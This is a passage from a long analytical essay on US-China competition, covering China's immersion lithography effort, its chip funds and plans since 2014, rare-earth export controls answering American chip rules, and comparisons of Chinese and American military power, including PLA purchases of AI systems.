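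Lithography will probably decide how far China's chipmaking can advance. In July 2026 the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna began making China's first immersion machines, which print through a layer of water to make finer patterns with 193-nanometre light. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and described the machines as far from matching ASML's. By the end of July Aishengna had delivered the first five for testing in factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, bin.ua reports.

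ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted in June that China would not make such machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five untested machines do not refute that forecast, since a factory may need many months to get one working reliably. But if Aishengna delivers 20 usable machines in 2027, the forecast will look much too slow.

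Extreme ultraviolet machines are further off. China had a prototype by December 2025 but remained years from production, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that another Chinese company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, claims more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines are domestic. The remaining few percent can matter a great deal. Some critical parts of the new immersion machines still come from Japan, according to bin.ua, so an American ally could delay China's replacement for a Dutch machine.

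## 2014 to 2025: how China answered

China set out to build its own chip industry well before the United States tried to limit it, so critics and defenders of the American controls disagree about how much of China's later effort was a response to them. Beijing's planning documents help settle this because they include dates and targets. China's use of minerals against the United States is easier to link to American actions, because several Chinese steps came within days of one.

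### What Beijing had already planned

Until about 2012, Chinese officials wrote about chips mainly as a foundation for economic growth. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022) traces the change to September 2013, when the Communist Party's newspaper reported that Vice Premier Ma Kai had linked the industry to "national information security". Ma's case was probably strengthened by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor who had revealed three months earlier how much the United States spied through technology companies. Beijing was treating chips as a security matter more than three years before Obama's science advisers warned about Chinese chip policy.

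In June 2014 the State Council published guidelines for the chip industry and announced a national investment fund and a group of senior officials to direct the industry, as China Daily (2014) reported. According to the translation in The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025), Chinese factories were to mass-produce chips at 28 or 32 nanometres by 2015 and at 14 or 16 nanometres by 2020, and the main parts of the industry were to reach an advanced international level by 2030. SMIC started making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, so it met the second target on time, though in small volumes. The government first planned a fund of 120 billion yuan, according to DIGITIMES, and eventually raised 138.7 billion.

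In May 2015, the State Council of China issued *Made in China 2025*, a broader plan for ten industries. It said the country's manufacturing was "large but not strong" and relied heavily on foreigners for key technologies. The council also feared that China would be squeezed between rich countries bringing factories home and poorer ones attracting new factories. That June, Premier Li Keqiang told foreign executives that "Chinese equipment" should be the core of the plan, according to The Wire China.

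This plan set a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in basic components and materials across all of manufacturing. Americans often cite the figure, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, misapplied it when it told the U.S. government that China had set a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025. The targets for chips are in *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), by the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into a Manufacturing Superpower, a body led by a vice premier. Its targets were for Chinese output to meet 49 percent of domestic demand in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030.

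Even these targets are hard to check. The committee put the figure for 2015 at 41 percent, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) gives only 16.6 percent for 2020. China's production did not collapse. The committee probably added up the sales of design, manufacturing and packaging firms, which counts the same chip more than once. The commission, which advises Congress, concluded that China had missed its target, and this is clearly right by the commission's own measure.

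In September 2015, the advisory committee also recommended a second and a third phase of the national fund and listed extreme ultraviolet lithography machines among the equipment for China to develop. This was almost four years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, so some of what later looked like China's answer to the controls was already planned.

### Bigger funds and full warehouses

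The first shock came in April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It bought about a quarter of its components from the United States, according to Gewirtz's *The Chinese Reassessment of Interdependence*, and within weeks it had stopped most of its operations. Trump lifted the ban that summer in return for a $1 billion fine, but Chinese leaders had seen one American order nearly close a company with about 75,000 employees. Xi had warned for years about dependence on foreign technology, and the ban made many more people take him seriously.

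A second national chip fund followed in 2019 and a third in May 2024. Fortune (2024) gives their sizes as 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) and 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), which makes the third about two and a half times as large as the first. The 2015 roadmap shows that the idea of these funds did not come from the controls, but the controls may well have affected the amounts. TechCentral (2024), carrying an agency report, wrote that the American rules had made Xi's drive for self-sufficiency more urgent. The government also raised the record sum for the third fund less than two years after investigators had detained several of the earlier funds' managers for suspected corruption, a scandal that might have led to a smaller fund had tensions been lower.

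The results are mixed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counts more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment by 2024, roughly three times what Congress set aside for American chip production. China's share of world capacity for older logic chips (28 nanometres and above) rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. But the commission expected Chinese factories to supply only about 30 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, and Chinese toolmakers had 16 percent of the home market for chipmaking equipment in 2024. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful* (2025) found that in most of the plan's industries Chinese companies still trailed foreign ones in revenue, market share and the most advanced technology.

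Chinese chip factories made up for weak local toolmakers by buying equipment abroad while they still could. According to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, more than two fifths of the world total. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, as the Dutch restrictions arrived. Some of the increase was stockpiling, but ASML was also filling old Chinese orders that it had been too busy to deliver. Unlike the funds, this surge was not part of the plans of 2014 and 2015, and the obvious explanation is that buyers expected the rules to get stricter.

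### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without advance publicity. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the export controls, was visiting China at the time, and Chinese internet users shared mock advertisements showing her as the phone's brand ambassador. The phone reached 5G speeds, although the U.S. government had allowed Huawei to buy only 4G chips from American suppliers. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes devices apart, concluded that SMIC had made the main processor with a 7-nanometre process.

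SMIC had already shipped a 7-nanometre chip in 2022, but it was a simple one for mining cryptocurrency. A phone processor is far more complicated, and Huawei needed millions of them. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". Huawei went on to sell millions of phones from the series, so her doubt soon proved wrong for phone chips.

It was more reasonable for AI chips, because they are much larger. Suppose a factory's wafers average one fatal defect per five square centimetres, scattered at random. About 82 percent of phone processors measuring 1 square centimetre would have no fatal defect (e^−0.2), but only 27 percent of AI chips measuring 6.5 square centimetres would (e^−1.3). The factory could make phone processors profitably and still struggle badly with AI chips.

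In Washington, opponents of the controls saw the Mate 60 Pro as evidence that they had failed, while supporters thought it showed they had come too late. SMIC almost certainly used immersion machines that ASML had sold it legally, which fits the supporters' view. TechInsights also found SK Hynix memory in the phone, although SK Hynix said it had stopped doing business with Huawei in 2020. The phone therefore depended on foreign machines and parts as well as real progress in China. Chinese state media presented it as a victory over American pressure.

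### How Beijing read American motives

Xi rarely criticised the United States by name in public, but on 6 March 2023, five months after the American chip rule of October 2022, he told political delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023) called this an unusual departure in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*. Xi also urged private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant (AFP, *China's Xi Jinping slams US-led 'suppression'*, 2023). His foreign minister, Qin Gang, soon repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

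The idea was much older than the chip rules. Gewirtz quotes He Xin, a government researcher who argued as early as 1990 that rich countries would feel threatened by a rising China and try to hold it down. Many Chinese thought him paranoid at the time. Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote in 2021 that the Chinese had long seen American interference in their internal affairs, aimed at changing the political system, as the greatest danger from the United States. If Washington fears China's power, even a democratic China would face controls, but if it objects to Communist rule, the conflict is about ideology and trade in chips is a side issue.

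Chinese writers disagreed more openly about what to do. In 2020, Gewirtz sorted them into three camps. Wang Fan of China Foreign Affairs University wanted China to reduce its dependence on the United States quickly, because that dependence restricted Beijing's strategic choices. Li Qingsi of Renmin University drew the same lesson from ZTE. Jin Canrong, also at Renmin, wanted to use American dependence on China against the United States. He listed a ban on rare earth exports as one option, but thought China's strongest was to shut American companies out of the Chinese market. Zeng Peiyan, a former vice premier, warned that separating the two economies would be a disaster for both countries and the world.

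Some scholars also doubted that China could win a technological separation. In January 2022 Wang Jisi's institute at Peking University published a study concluding that separation would hurt both countries and would probably hurt China more. The institute soon took it offline. Few such assessments have appeared in China since, so it is hard to know whether experts came to agree with Xi or stopped disagreeing in public. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan set the aim of the largest possible American lead. This must have made the moderates' case harder, because those who spoke of containment could now quote a U.S. official.

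On 10 April 2020, Xi gave economic officials two tasks in a speech published that November as *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (Xi, 2020). The first was to build supply chains that could keep running inside China in an emergency, with at least one alternative source for every important product. The second was to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" so that China had the means to deter others. In the same speech, he opposed the "weaponization" of supply chains.

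In a widely used English translation, Xi seeks deterrence "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", which sounds like a threat. The Chinese sentence reads more naturally as deterrence *against* foreigners who cut off supply to China, which sounds like self-defence. In practice officials would do much the same under either reading, because deterring a cut-off requires the ability to impose one, and this creates the same security dilemma with supply chains as with weapons.

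### Why both sides had something to cut off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how ordinary commerce gives governments this kind of power. They argue that economic networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whichever bank, website or supplier already has the most connections, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them. Many economists and political scientists had instead expected globalisation to spread power widely, with every country depending on many others.

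A state can exploit a hub in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect" after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network. A government with a hub on its territory also needs legal and administrative institutions that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States had these institutions for international payments. On the internet, they thought it could spy on others but lacked the domestic authority to demand that they be cut off.

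The theory fits chips well, since the United States had authority over design software and key machines and had an export bureau to exercise it. It fits minerals less obviously, because Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers and found that most hubs were in rich Western countries. Rare earths are an exception on both counts because of how the ore is processed after mining.

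Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, most of them fairly common. Australia, Brazil and the United States have large deposits. But the elements occur together and are so chemically alike that separating them takes a lot of work. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and runs the solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates neighbouring elements only slightly. The process often leaves radioactive waste. Factories then turn the purified metals into magnets, which is also specialised work.

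China's share of the rare earth supply chain rises at each step from mine to magnet. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the strongest type of magnet. The Mountain Pass mine in California once led the world in rare earths, yet until 2025 its owner sent most of its ore to China for refining. A new mine outside China therefore does little to reduce dependence on China unless someone also builds a refinery and a magnet plant.

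Supply is tightest for dysprosium and terbium. A magnet of neodymium, iron and boron weakens when it gets hot, and adding a small amount of either metal prevents this. Electric cars and guided missiles both need magnets that withstand heat. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare earth metals and compounds in 2024, which helps to explain why the choke point lasted so long. Few investors would build a refinery to serve such a small market when Chinese producers could undercut it.

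Beijing also had to build the institutions that the theory requires. It passed its first comprehensive export control law in 2020, and detailed regulations on dual-use goods took effect on 1 December 2024. Article 49 of these regulations allowed officials to require exporters outside China to obtain licences, a power they first used ten months later, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*.

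### From Micron to magnets

China's first responses to the chip controls were narrow. They grew broader in late 2024 and much more damaging in 2025. The table shows the main steps.

| Chinese step | What came before it | Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | U.S. chip rule of October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands agree to join | Operators of critical infrastructure may not buy chips from Micron | Micron sees a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk |
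| 3 July 2023 | The Netherlands publishes its lithography rule on 30 June | Licences for gallium and germanium | No recorded exports in August; sales later resume |
| 20 October 2023 | U.S. tightens its chip rule on 17 October | Licences for more kinds of graphite, used in batteries | Exports fall briefly; no lasting shortage |
| 3 December 2024 | U.S. restricts memory and tools on 2 December | No gallium, germanium or antimony for the United States | Prices rise; supplies arrive through other countries |
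| 4 April 2025 | U.S. announces a 34 percent tariff on 2 April | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them | Magnet exports in May are 74 percent lower than a year earlier |
| 9 October 2025 | U.S. extends the Entity List to subsidiaries on 29 September | Licences for more minerals and for some foreign-made goods | Trump threatens a further 100 percent tariff |

The ban on Micron did China little harm because Chinese customers could buy similar memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or CXMT. Chinese regulators cited cybersecurity and never called the ban retaliation, but they had opened their review of Micron on the day Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment.

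The gallium and germanium rule was the first to use minerals. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre and night-vision lenses. China makes about 98 percent of the world's primary gallium. Other countries could also extract it, since it is a by-product of aluminium refining, but several had stopped because Chinese gallium was cheaper. The rule required a licence for every destination and banned none, so its main immediate effect was to show what Beijing could do. It also let Chinese officials see who was buying, a modest form of the panopticon effect.

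The ban of December 2024 went further by singling out the United States and forbidding people in other countries to pass the minerals on to it. But enforcement was weak. Reuters found that in the months after the ban, American buyers imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined, much of it probably Chinese. The U.S. Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt in gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. China could now inconvenience American industry, but not yet enough to change American policy.

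Rare earth magnets gave China leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export them, in response to Trump's tariffs rather than a new chip control. The requirement covered all countries, and Chinese officials were slow to approve applications. In May a lack of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. Late that month Washington suspended sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the suspension in July, after the two governments agreed to let magnets flow again, and by August China's magnet exports were back to about their normal level.

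Except in the Micron case, each Chinese step in the table came one to ten days after the event listed beside it. This timing is strong evidence that Beijing chose when to act in response to American and allied moves. It is weaker evidence that those moves determined what the measures contained, because officials need months to prepare a list of controlled materials and seem to have kept some measures ready for a suitable occasion.

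### The rules of 9 October 2025

The Ministry of Commerce issued six notices on one day, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. They covered five more rare earths, refining equipment and know-how, battery materials and very hard industrial materials. Most were to take effect on 8 November. Only four rare earths remained uncontrolled, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. Two of these, neodymium and praseodymium, are the main ingredients of ordinary magnets, so Beijing had left much of its everyday rare earth trade uncontrolled.

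The most ambitious notice applied to goods made outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identified in it Chinese versions of three American rules: the rule on foreign goods with American content, the foreign direct product rule, and the new rule on subsidiaries. The table compares American practice with the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025).

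| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Usually more than 25 percent of the value | 0.1 percent of the value or more |
| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | American chip machines and software | Chinese methods of mining, refining and magnet-making |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | If 50 percent owned | If 50 percent owned |
| Chips that get special scrutiny | Processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below; flash memory with 128 layers or more | Processors at 14 nanometres or below; memory with 256 layers or more |

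A Japanese company shipping a $200 motor to a German factory would have needed Beijing's permission if the motor's magnets contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the usual American threshold, a foreign product of that price can contain up to $50 of controlled American parts without needing Washington's permission, although Washington counts even the smallest American content in some chipmaking tools. China's 0.1 percent threshold would still have covered a great many motors. Each seller, anywhere in the world, would also have had to give the next buyer a form stating the share of Chinese rare earths.

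Chip factories use rare earths in the magnets inside their machines and in "sputtering targets", metal discs from which a machine knocks atoms onto a wafer to form a thin film. The ministry said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI research "with potential military uses". It would in principle refuse exports of anything that could improve another country's military potential. This closely resembles the American reasoning about military-civil fusion, in which a possible military use is enough to stop a civilian sale. Beijing's stated reason was also similar. It wanted to stop foreigners from getting around its rules and supplying military users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*.

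American officials called the rules an attempt to control the world's supply chains. Chinese officials had said roughly the same about the foreign direct product rule since 2020. Both descriptions were fair, but BIS had enforced its rules for years against companies that needed American technology and the dollar, while the Chinese ministry had much less practice. Minerals had apparently still reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite the ministry's December 2024 ban on passing them on, and nobody knew whether it could inspect millions of motors.

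On 10 October 2025, Trump announced a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "any and all critical software", both to begin on 1 November. The part of China's notice on rare-earth export controls that covered foreign-made goods was due to begin on 1 December. Neither the American measures nor that part of the notice had taken effect when Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The notice is now due to take effect in January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths*.

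## 2021 to 2026: is China a military peer?

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI called China a peer in AI. Over the next five years the Pentagon used several other labels for China's overall power, each with a slightly different meaning.

### From "pacing challenge" to "second most powerful"

Lloyd Austin and Kathleen Hicks, the Pentagon's new leaders, called China the "pacing threat" in February 2021, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Biden Announces DOD China Task Force* (2021). A task force then spent four months checking whether the department's programmes reflected that view. Austin acted on its advice in June, and the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Directive on China Task Force Recommendations* named China the "number one pacing challenge". An official said the directive was about "getting the department's house in order", according to Stars and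 Stripes' *Pentagon implements China Task Force recommendations to close gap between DOD priorities* (2021). The Pentagon had made China its top priority in 2018 but had evidently not organised itself accordingly.

The National Defense Strategy of October 2022 called China "the overall pacing challenge" and Russia an "acute threat", as Radio Free Asia's *National Defense Strategy says China is the biggest challenge to the US* (2022) reported. In practice, when Asia and Europe needed the same forces, Asia came first. Officials could set these priorities without believing that Chinese forces equalled American ones.

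The Trump administration dropped the phrase. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy*, published in December 2025, uses "near-peers" to describe the two countries' economic relationship, not their armed forces. The White House claimed that the United States had the world's strongest military and promised to deter a war over Taiwan, "ideally by preserving military overmatch", meaning clear superiority. It also promised forces able to defeat aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan and the Philippines towards the Malay Peninsula. IGCC, a University of California research institute, saw no weakening of American support for Taiwan in the new wording.

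In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published a *National Defense Strategy* that ranked defending the American homeland first and deterring China second. It describes China as the second most powerful country in the world and "the most powerful state relative to us since the 19th century". It commits the Pentagon to a "denial defense", meaning the ability to make a Chinese attack fail, and says the United States does not want to dominate China. Bonny Lin and Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed in *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* that in the strategy the Pentagon no longer called China a strategic competitor and did not mention Taiwan by name. They did not think the Pentagon had become less concerned with Chinese forces.

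Denial is a more modest goal than overmatch. A defender can stop an invasion by sinking enough of the fleet, without having to control the sea afterwards, so the Pentagon could pursue denial even if it doubted it could stay superior near the Chinese coast.

The comparison with the 19th century is accurate on economic size. The Soviet economy probably never exceeded 60 percent of the American one, while China's was just under two thirds as large in 2024 at market exchange rates, about the same proportion as Ardania's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that specialises in nuclear strategy, objected that the statement is "patently false" if nuclear weapons count as a measure of power. The Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States in the 1980s, while China now has a fraction of the American or Russian arsenal.

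### How much China spends

RAND's definition of a peer begins with power, and military spending is the usual first measure of it. China's official defence budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or about $232 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated actual spending at $314 billion, because it includes items that Beijing budgets elsewhere, such as the paramilitary police, the coast guard and some military research. SIPRI's figure for the United States was $997 billion, more than three times as much.

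The larger dispute is about prices. A Chinese soldier or shipyard welder earns far less than an American one, so a dollar spent in China buys more. Prices across the Chinese economy are about half what the exchange rate implies, and doubling SIPRI's figure gives roughly $630 billion. In 2024, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated China's 2022 spending at $711 billion. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham argued the same year that such totals apply civilian prices to things like jet engines, for which China has no such price advantage, and add hidden Chinese spending without adding comparable American items such as veterans' benefits. They estimated about $470 billion, a little over a third of the American total counted in the same way.

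That seems the fairest comparison of what the two countries spend, but it covers everything from pensions to fuel. The two may already spend equally on new equipment. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported in December 2026 that a consultancy, the Long Term Strategy Group, put Chinese procurement at $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's. That is half of SIPRI's estimate of China's total military spending, whereas Beijing said equipment took 41 percent of its budget in 2017. The consultancy has therefore probably adjusted for lower prices or found a good deal of hidden spending. If its figure is right, China is adding to its forces as fast as the United States, though from a smaller stock.

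China could also spend much more on its military. SIPRI estimates that China spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on defense, against 3.4 percent for the United States. RAND's test is based on what each side could do after mobilizing its resources, so China's lower share counts in its favor.

### What the money has bought

The table compares U.S. and Chinese forces, using figures mostly from the Pentagon, U.S. intelligence testimony, congressional researchers and the Federation of American Scientists. The rounder figures are estimates from 2024 to 2026.

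| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and submarines | Over 370 | About 295 |
| Total weight of the fleet | 2 to 3 million tons | Over 4 million tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 3, with conventional engines | 11, with nuclear engines |
| Stealth fighters | Over 300 | Over 700 |
| Aerial refuelling tankers | A few dozen at most | Over 400 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | About 400 | 400 |
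| Nuclear warheads | Just over 600 | About 3,700 |
| Military bases abroad | 2 | At least 128 |
| Treaty allies | 1 (North Korea) | Over 50 |

China has more ships than the United States, but many are small and built for nearby waters. American ships are larger, carry roughly twice as many missile launch tubes and can stay at sea far from home. Numbers still matter near Taiwan, because China can keep almost its whole fleet there while the United States spreads its own across several oceans.

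Missiles are China's greatest strength. James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2026 that China had 3,450 of them, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, a Ukrainian report of his testimony. They include 550 DF-26s, which can reach Guam and strike land targets or aircraft carriers. The DF-26 is an especially dangerous case of Jervis's problem of indistinguishable weapons, because it can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and an opponent cannot tell which until it lands.

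The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* describes a newer missile, the DF-27, with a range of up to 8,000 kilometres. Andrew Erickson of the U.S. Naval War College calls it the first operational intercontinental missile with a non-nuclear warhead. It could hit Alaska, Hawaii and the north-western United States without either side using a nuclear weapon. But China may have few of these missiles, and each would deliver about as much explosive as a bomb from an aircraft.

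China is a long way from nuclear parity with the United States. In December 2025 the Pentagon put China's arsenal in the low 600s and noted "a slower rate of production" than the hundred or so warheads a year it had reported since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Adams expected about 400 more over five years. But China needs far fewer than 3,700 warheads to destroy the largest American cities, so even a much smaller arsenal can make an American president hesitate to strike the Chinese mainland.

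### Reach and staying power

China most clearly fails the global-scale part of RAND's definition. It opened a base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, in 2017, and Erickson (2025) pointed out in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that a facility at Ream in Cambodia is now in operation. In June 2025 American bombers flew from Missouri to attack nuclear sites in Iran and back, refuelling in the air several times. China has too few tankers to do anything similar. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study based partly on interviews with officers who have met the PLA at sea and in the air, concluded that limited bases, airlift and sealift restrict what the PLA can do outside the First Island Chain.

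They also called submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel". The navy has been slow to learn how to find foreign submarines, which could attack an invasion fleet even where missiles keep American surface ships away.

It is harder to judge which side could better sustain a long war. In the first months both sides would use up missiles faster than they could make them, and after that, industrial capacity would matter more. A U.S. Navy estimate puts the capacity of Chinese shipyards at more than 200 times that of American ones. Imperial Japan lost the Pacific war partly because it could not replace its ships, and the United States would have the same problem today. Most Chinese yards build cargo ships, but their welders and dry docks could also be used for warships, and Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judged that Beijing was probably getting better at mobilizing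 civilian resources for war. A long war could also strain China, which imports more than 70 percent of its crude oil, mostly by sea. The next largest shipbuilders, South Korea and Japan, are American allies, but their yards are well within range of Chinese missiles.

### An army without a recent war

China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and did badly. Chinese officers worry openly about this. They call the complacency of a long peace the "peace disease", the phrase Jones and his colleagues borrowed. Blasko (2019), a retired American army officer who reads the PLA's newspapers, told Congress that published criticism of its commanders had grown under Xi Jinping and probably made Chinese leaders more cautious. American forces have fought almost continuously since 2001, but mostly against enemies without a navy or modern aircraft, and no living American admiral has commanded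 a fleet against an equal navy.

Xi has also removed many of his own generals. Six officers joined him on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, in October 2022. Only one was still in good standing by the end of January 2026. That month the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both had fought against Vietnam, so the commission lost its combat veterans. Tirk (2026), writing for Marine Corps University, reports that official newspapers accused purged officers of corruption, undermining Xi's authority and damaging the PLA's ability to fight.

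One reading is that the PLA is in no state to start a war. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath 2025), published by RAND, argues that the PLA's real purpose is to keep the Communist Party in power, and that commanders promoted for loyalty will use even good weapons poorly. Jones and his colleagues add that corruption has caused problems such as defective equipment and falsified training records. The other reading is that Xi is purging the PLA because he wants it to be able to fight, so today's disruption may leave a better military in a few years. Both may be true at different times, and nobody outside the leadership can tell how long the damage will last.

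Jones has stressed both the strengths and the weaknesses of the Chinese military. In *And Thanks to a Crumbling Defense Industrial Base, America Is Not* (2024), an essay about readiness for war, he disputed the claim that it is overrated. The 2026 study examines its weaknesses, partly because other analysts had written mostly about its strengths. The two positions are consistent because a military can own good equipment without using it well.

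### A war over Taiwan

Most of China's weaknesses would matter less in a war over Taiwan. Its ships could refuel at home, its aircraft would need few tankers, and its missiles could reach almost every American base in the area. The Pentagon's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), puts the reach of Chinese strikes at 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometres). The Pentagon believes that China aims to have forces capable of winning such a war by late 2027, though this is not a date for an invasion. Adams testified that Chinese leaders were not yet confident in their forces, especially if the United States intervened, and that the costs of using force probably still outweighed the benefits.

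The best-known public test is a CSIS wargame published in January 2023. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran it 24 times with different players and assumptions, simulating the first weeks of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion. But the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, between 10 and 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft, and about 3,200 of its troops died in three weeks. Missiles destroyed roughly nine tenths of the lost aircraft on the ground. China lost 155 combat aircraft and 138 major ships, and about 10,000 of its troops died.

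The defenders' success depended on four conditions. Taiwanese troops had to keep fighting. American forces had to join in directly and almost immediately, because nobody could ship weapons to a surrounded island as they had done for Ukraine. Japan had to allow combat operations from American bases on its territory. And the United States needed enough long-range anti-ship missiles; it used up its stock within about a week. In the scenario where Taiwan fought alone, China won. The game's designers excluded nuclear weapons.

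CSIS later tested some of these assumptions. In a second game, published in December 2024, players could use nuclear weapons, and Chinese teams felt the greatest pressure to do so when their invasion was about to fail. A successful conventional defence might therefore create the greatest risk of nuclear use. A third game, published in July 2025, simulated a blockade 26 times. Taiwan's imported natural gas ran out in about ten days, and players struggled to keep the confrontation from growing into a larger war.

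A wargame cannot measure how well people will fight. Its designers can count missiles and estimate how many will hit, but they largely have to guess whether a Chinese commander would report bad news to his superiors. If Heath is right about the PLA, the CSIS results may overstate how well China would do. *Peace Disease* warns that the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", or finding and hitting targets that were not in the original plan, such as a moving carrier. But the results may also overstate the defenders' chances, since all four conditions depend partly on politics in Washington, Tokyo and Taipei.

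Near Taiwan, China meets the central test in RAND's definition, because the outcome of a conflict there would be in doubt even if the United States responded promptly. It does not meet the test of a sustained worldwide contest, so overall it is a near-peer, like Ardania.

### AI in the PLA

Chinese military writers describe three stages in the development of warfare. "Mechanized" forces depend on vehicles and guns, and "informatized" forces connect them with sensors and networks. In "intelligentized" warfare, AI interprets the information, proposes decisions and controls machines. The government's 2019 defence white paper described this last stage as approaching. The idea fits a broader PLA view of war as a fight between entire systems, which RAND's *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* examines. On this view, instead of destroying every American ship, an attacker can blind the satellites,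 cut the links or overwhelm the headquarters on which the ships depend. Software that quickly finds the weakest point in such a system would be very valuable.

The PLA's purchases are better evidence of what it is doing than its doctrine, which shows what it wants. In September 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and their research institutes won the most contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three quarters were private companies or other suppliers outside the traditional arms industry, most of them founded after 2010. iFlytek Digital, which is linked to China's best-known speech-recognition company, was among the most successful. The PLA's purchases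 included drones, software for analysing satellite images and tools for commanders.

These records weaken Kania and Laskai's 2021 argument that military-civil fusion was more aspiration than fact, at least for AI. They do not show that every Chinese technology company works for the PLA. Most winners received only one contract, and a count of notices does not show how much the PLA paid or whether the products worked. The count also leaves out secret purchases, which are probably the most important.

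The PLA has used American chips as well. An earlier CSET study identified 97 AI chips in public Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. In January 2024 Reuters found that military bodies and universities had kept buying restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 rule. Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, bought six A100s to train a model, and a PLA unit in Wuxi asked for three. These numbers are tiny compared with the 10,000 chips in the imaginary order, but they may understate the PLA's access to computing power, since it could rent from a civilian data centre without ordering any chips.

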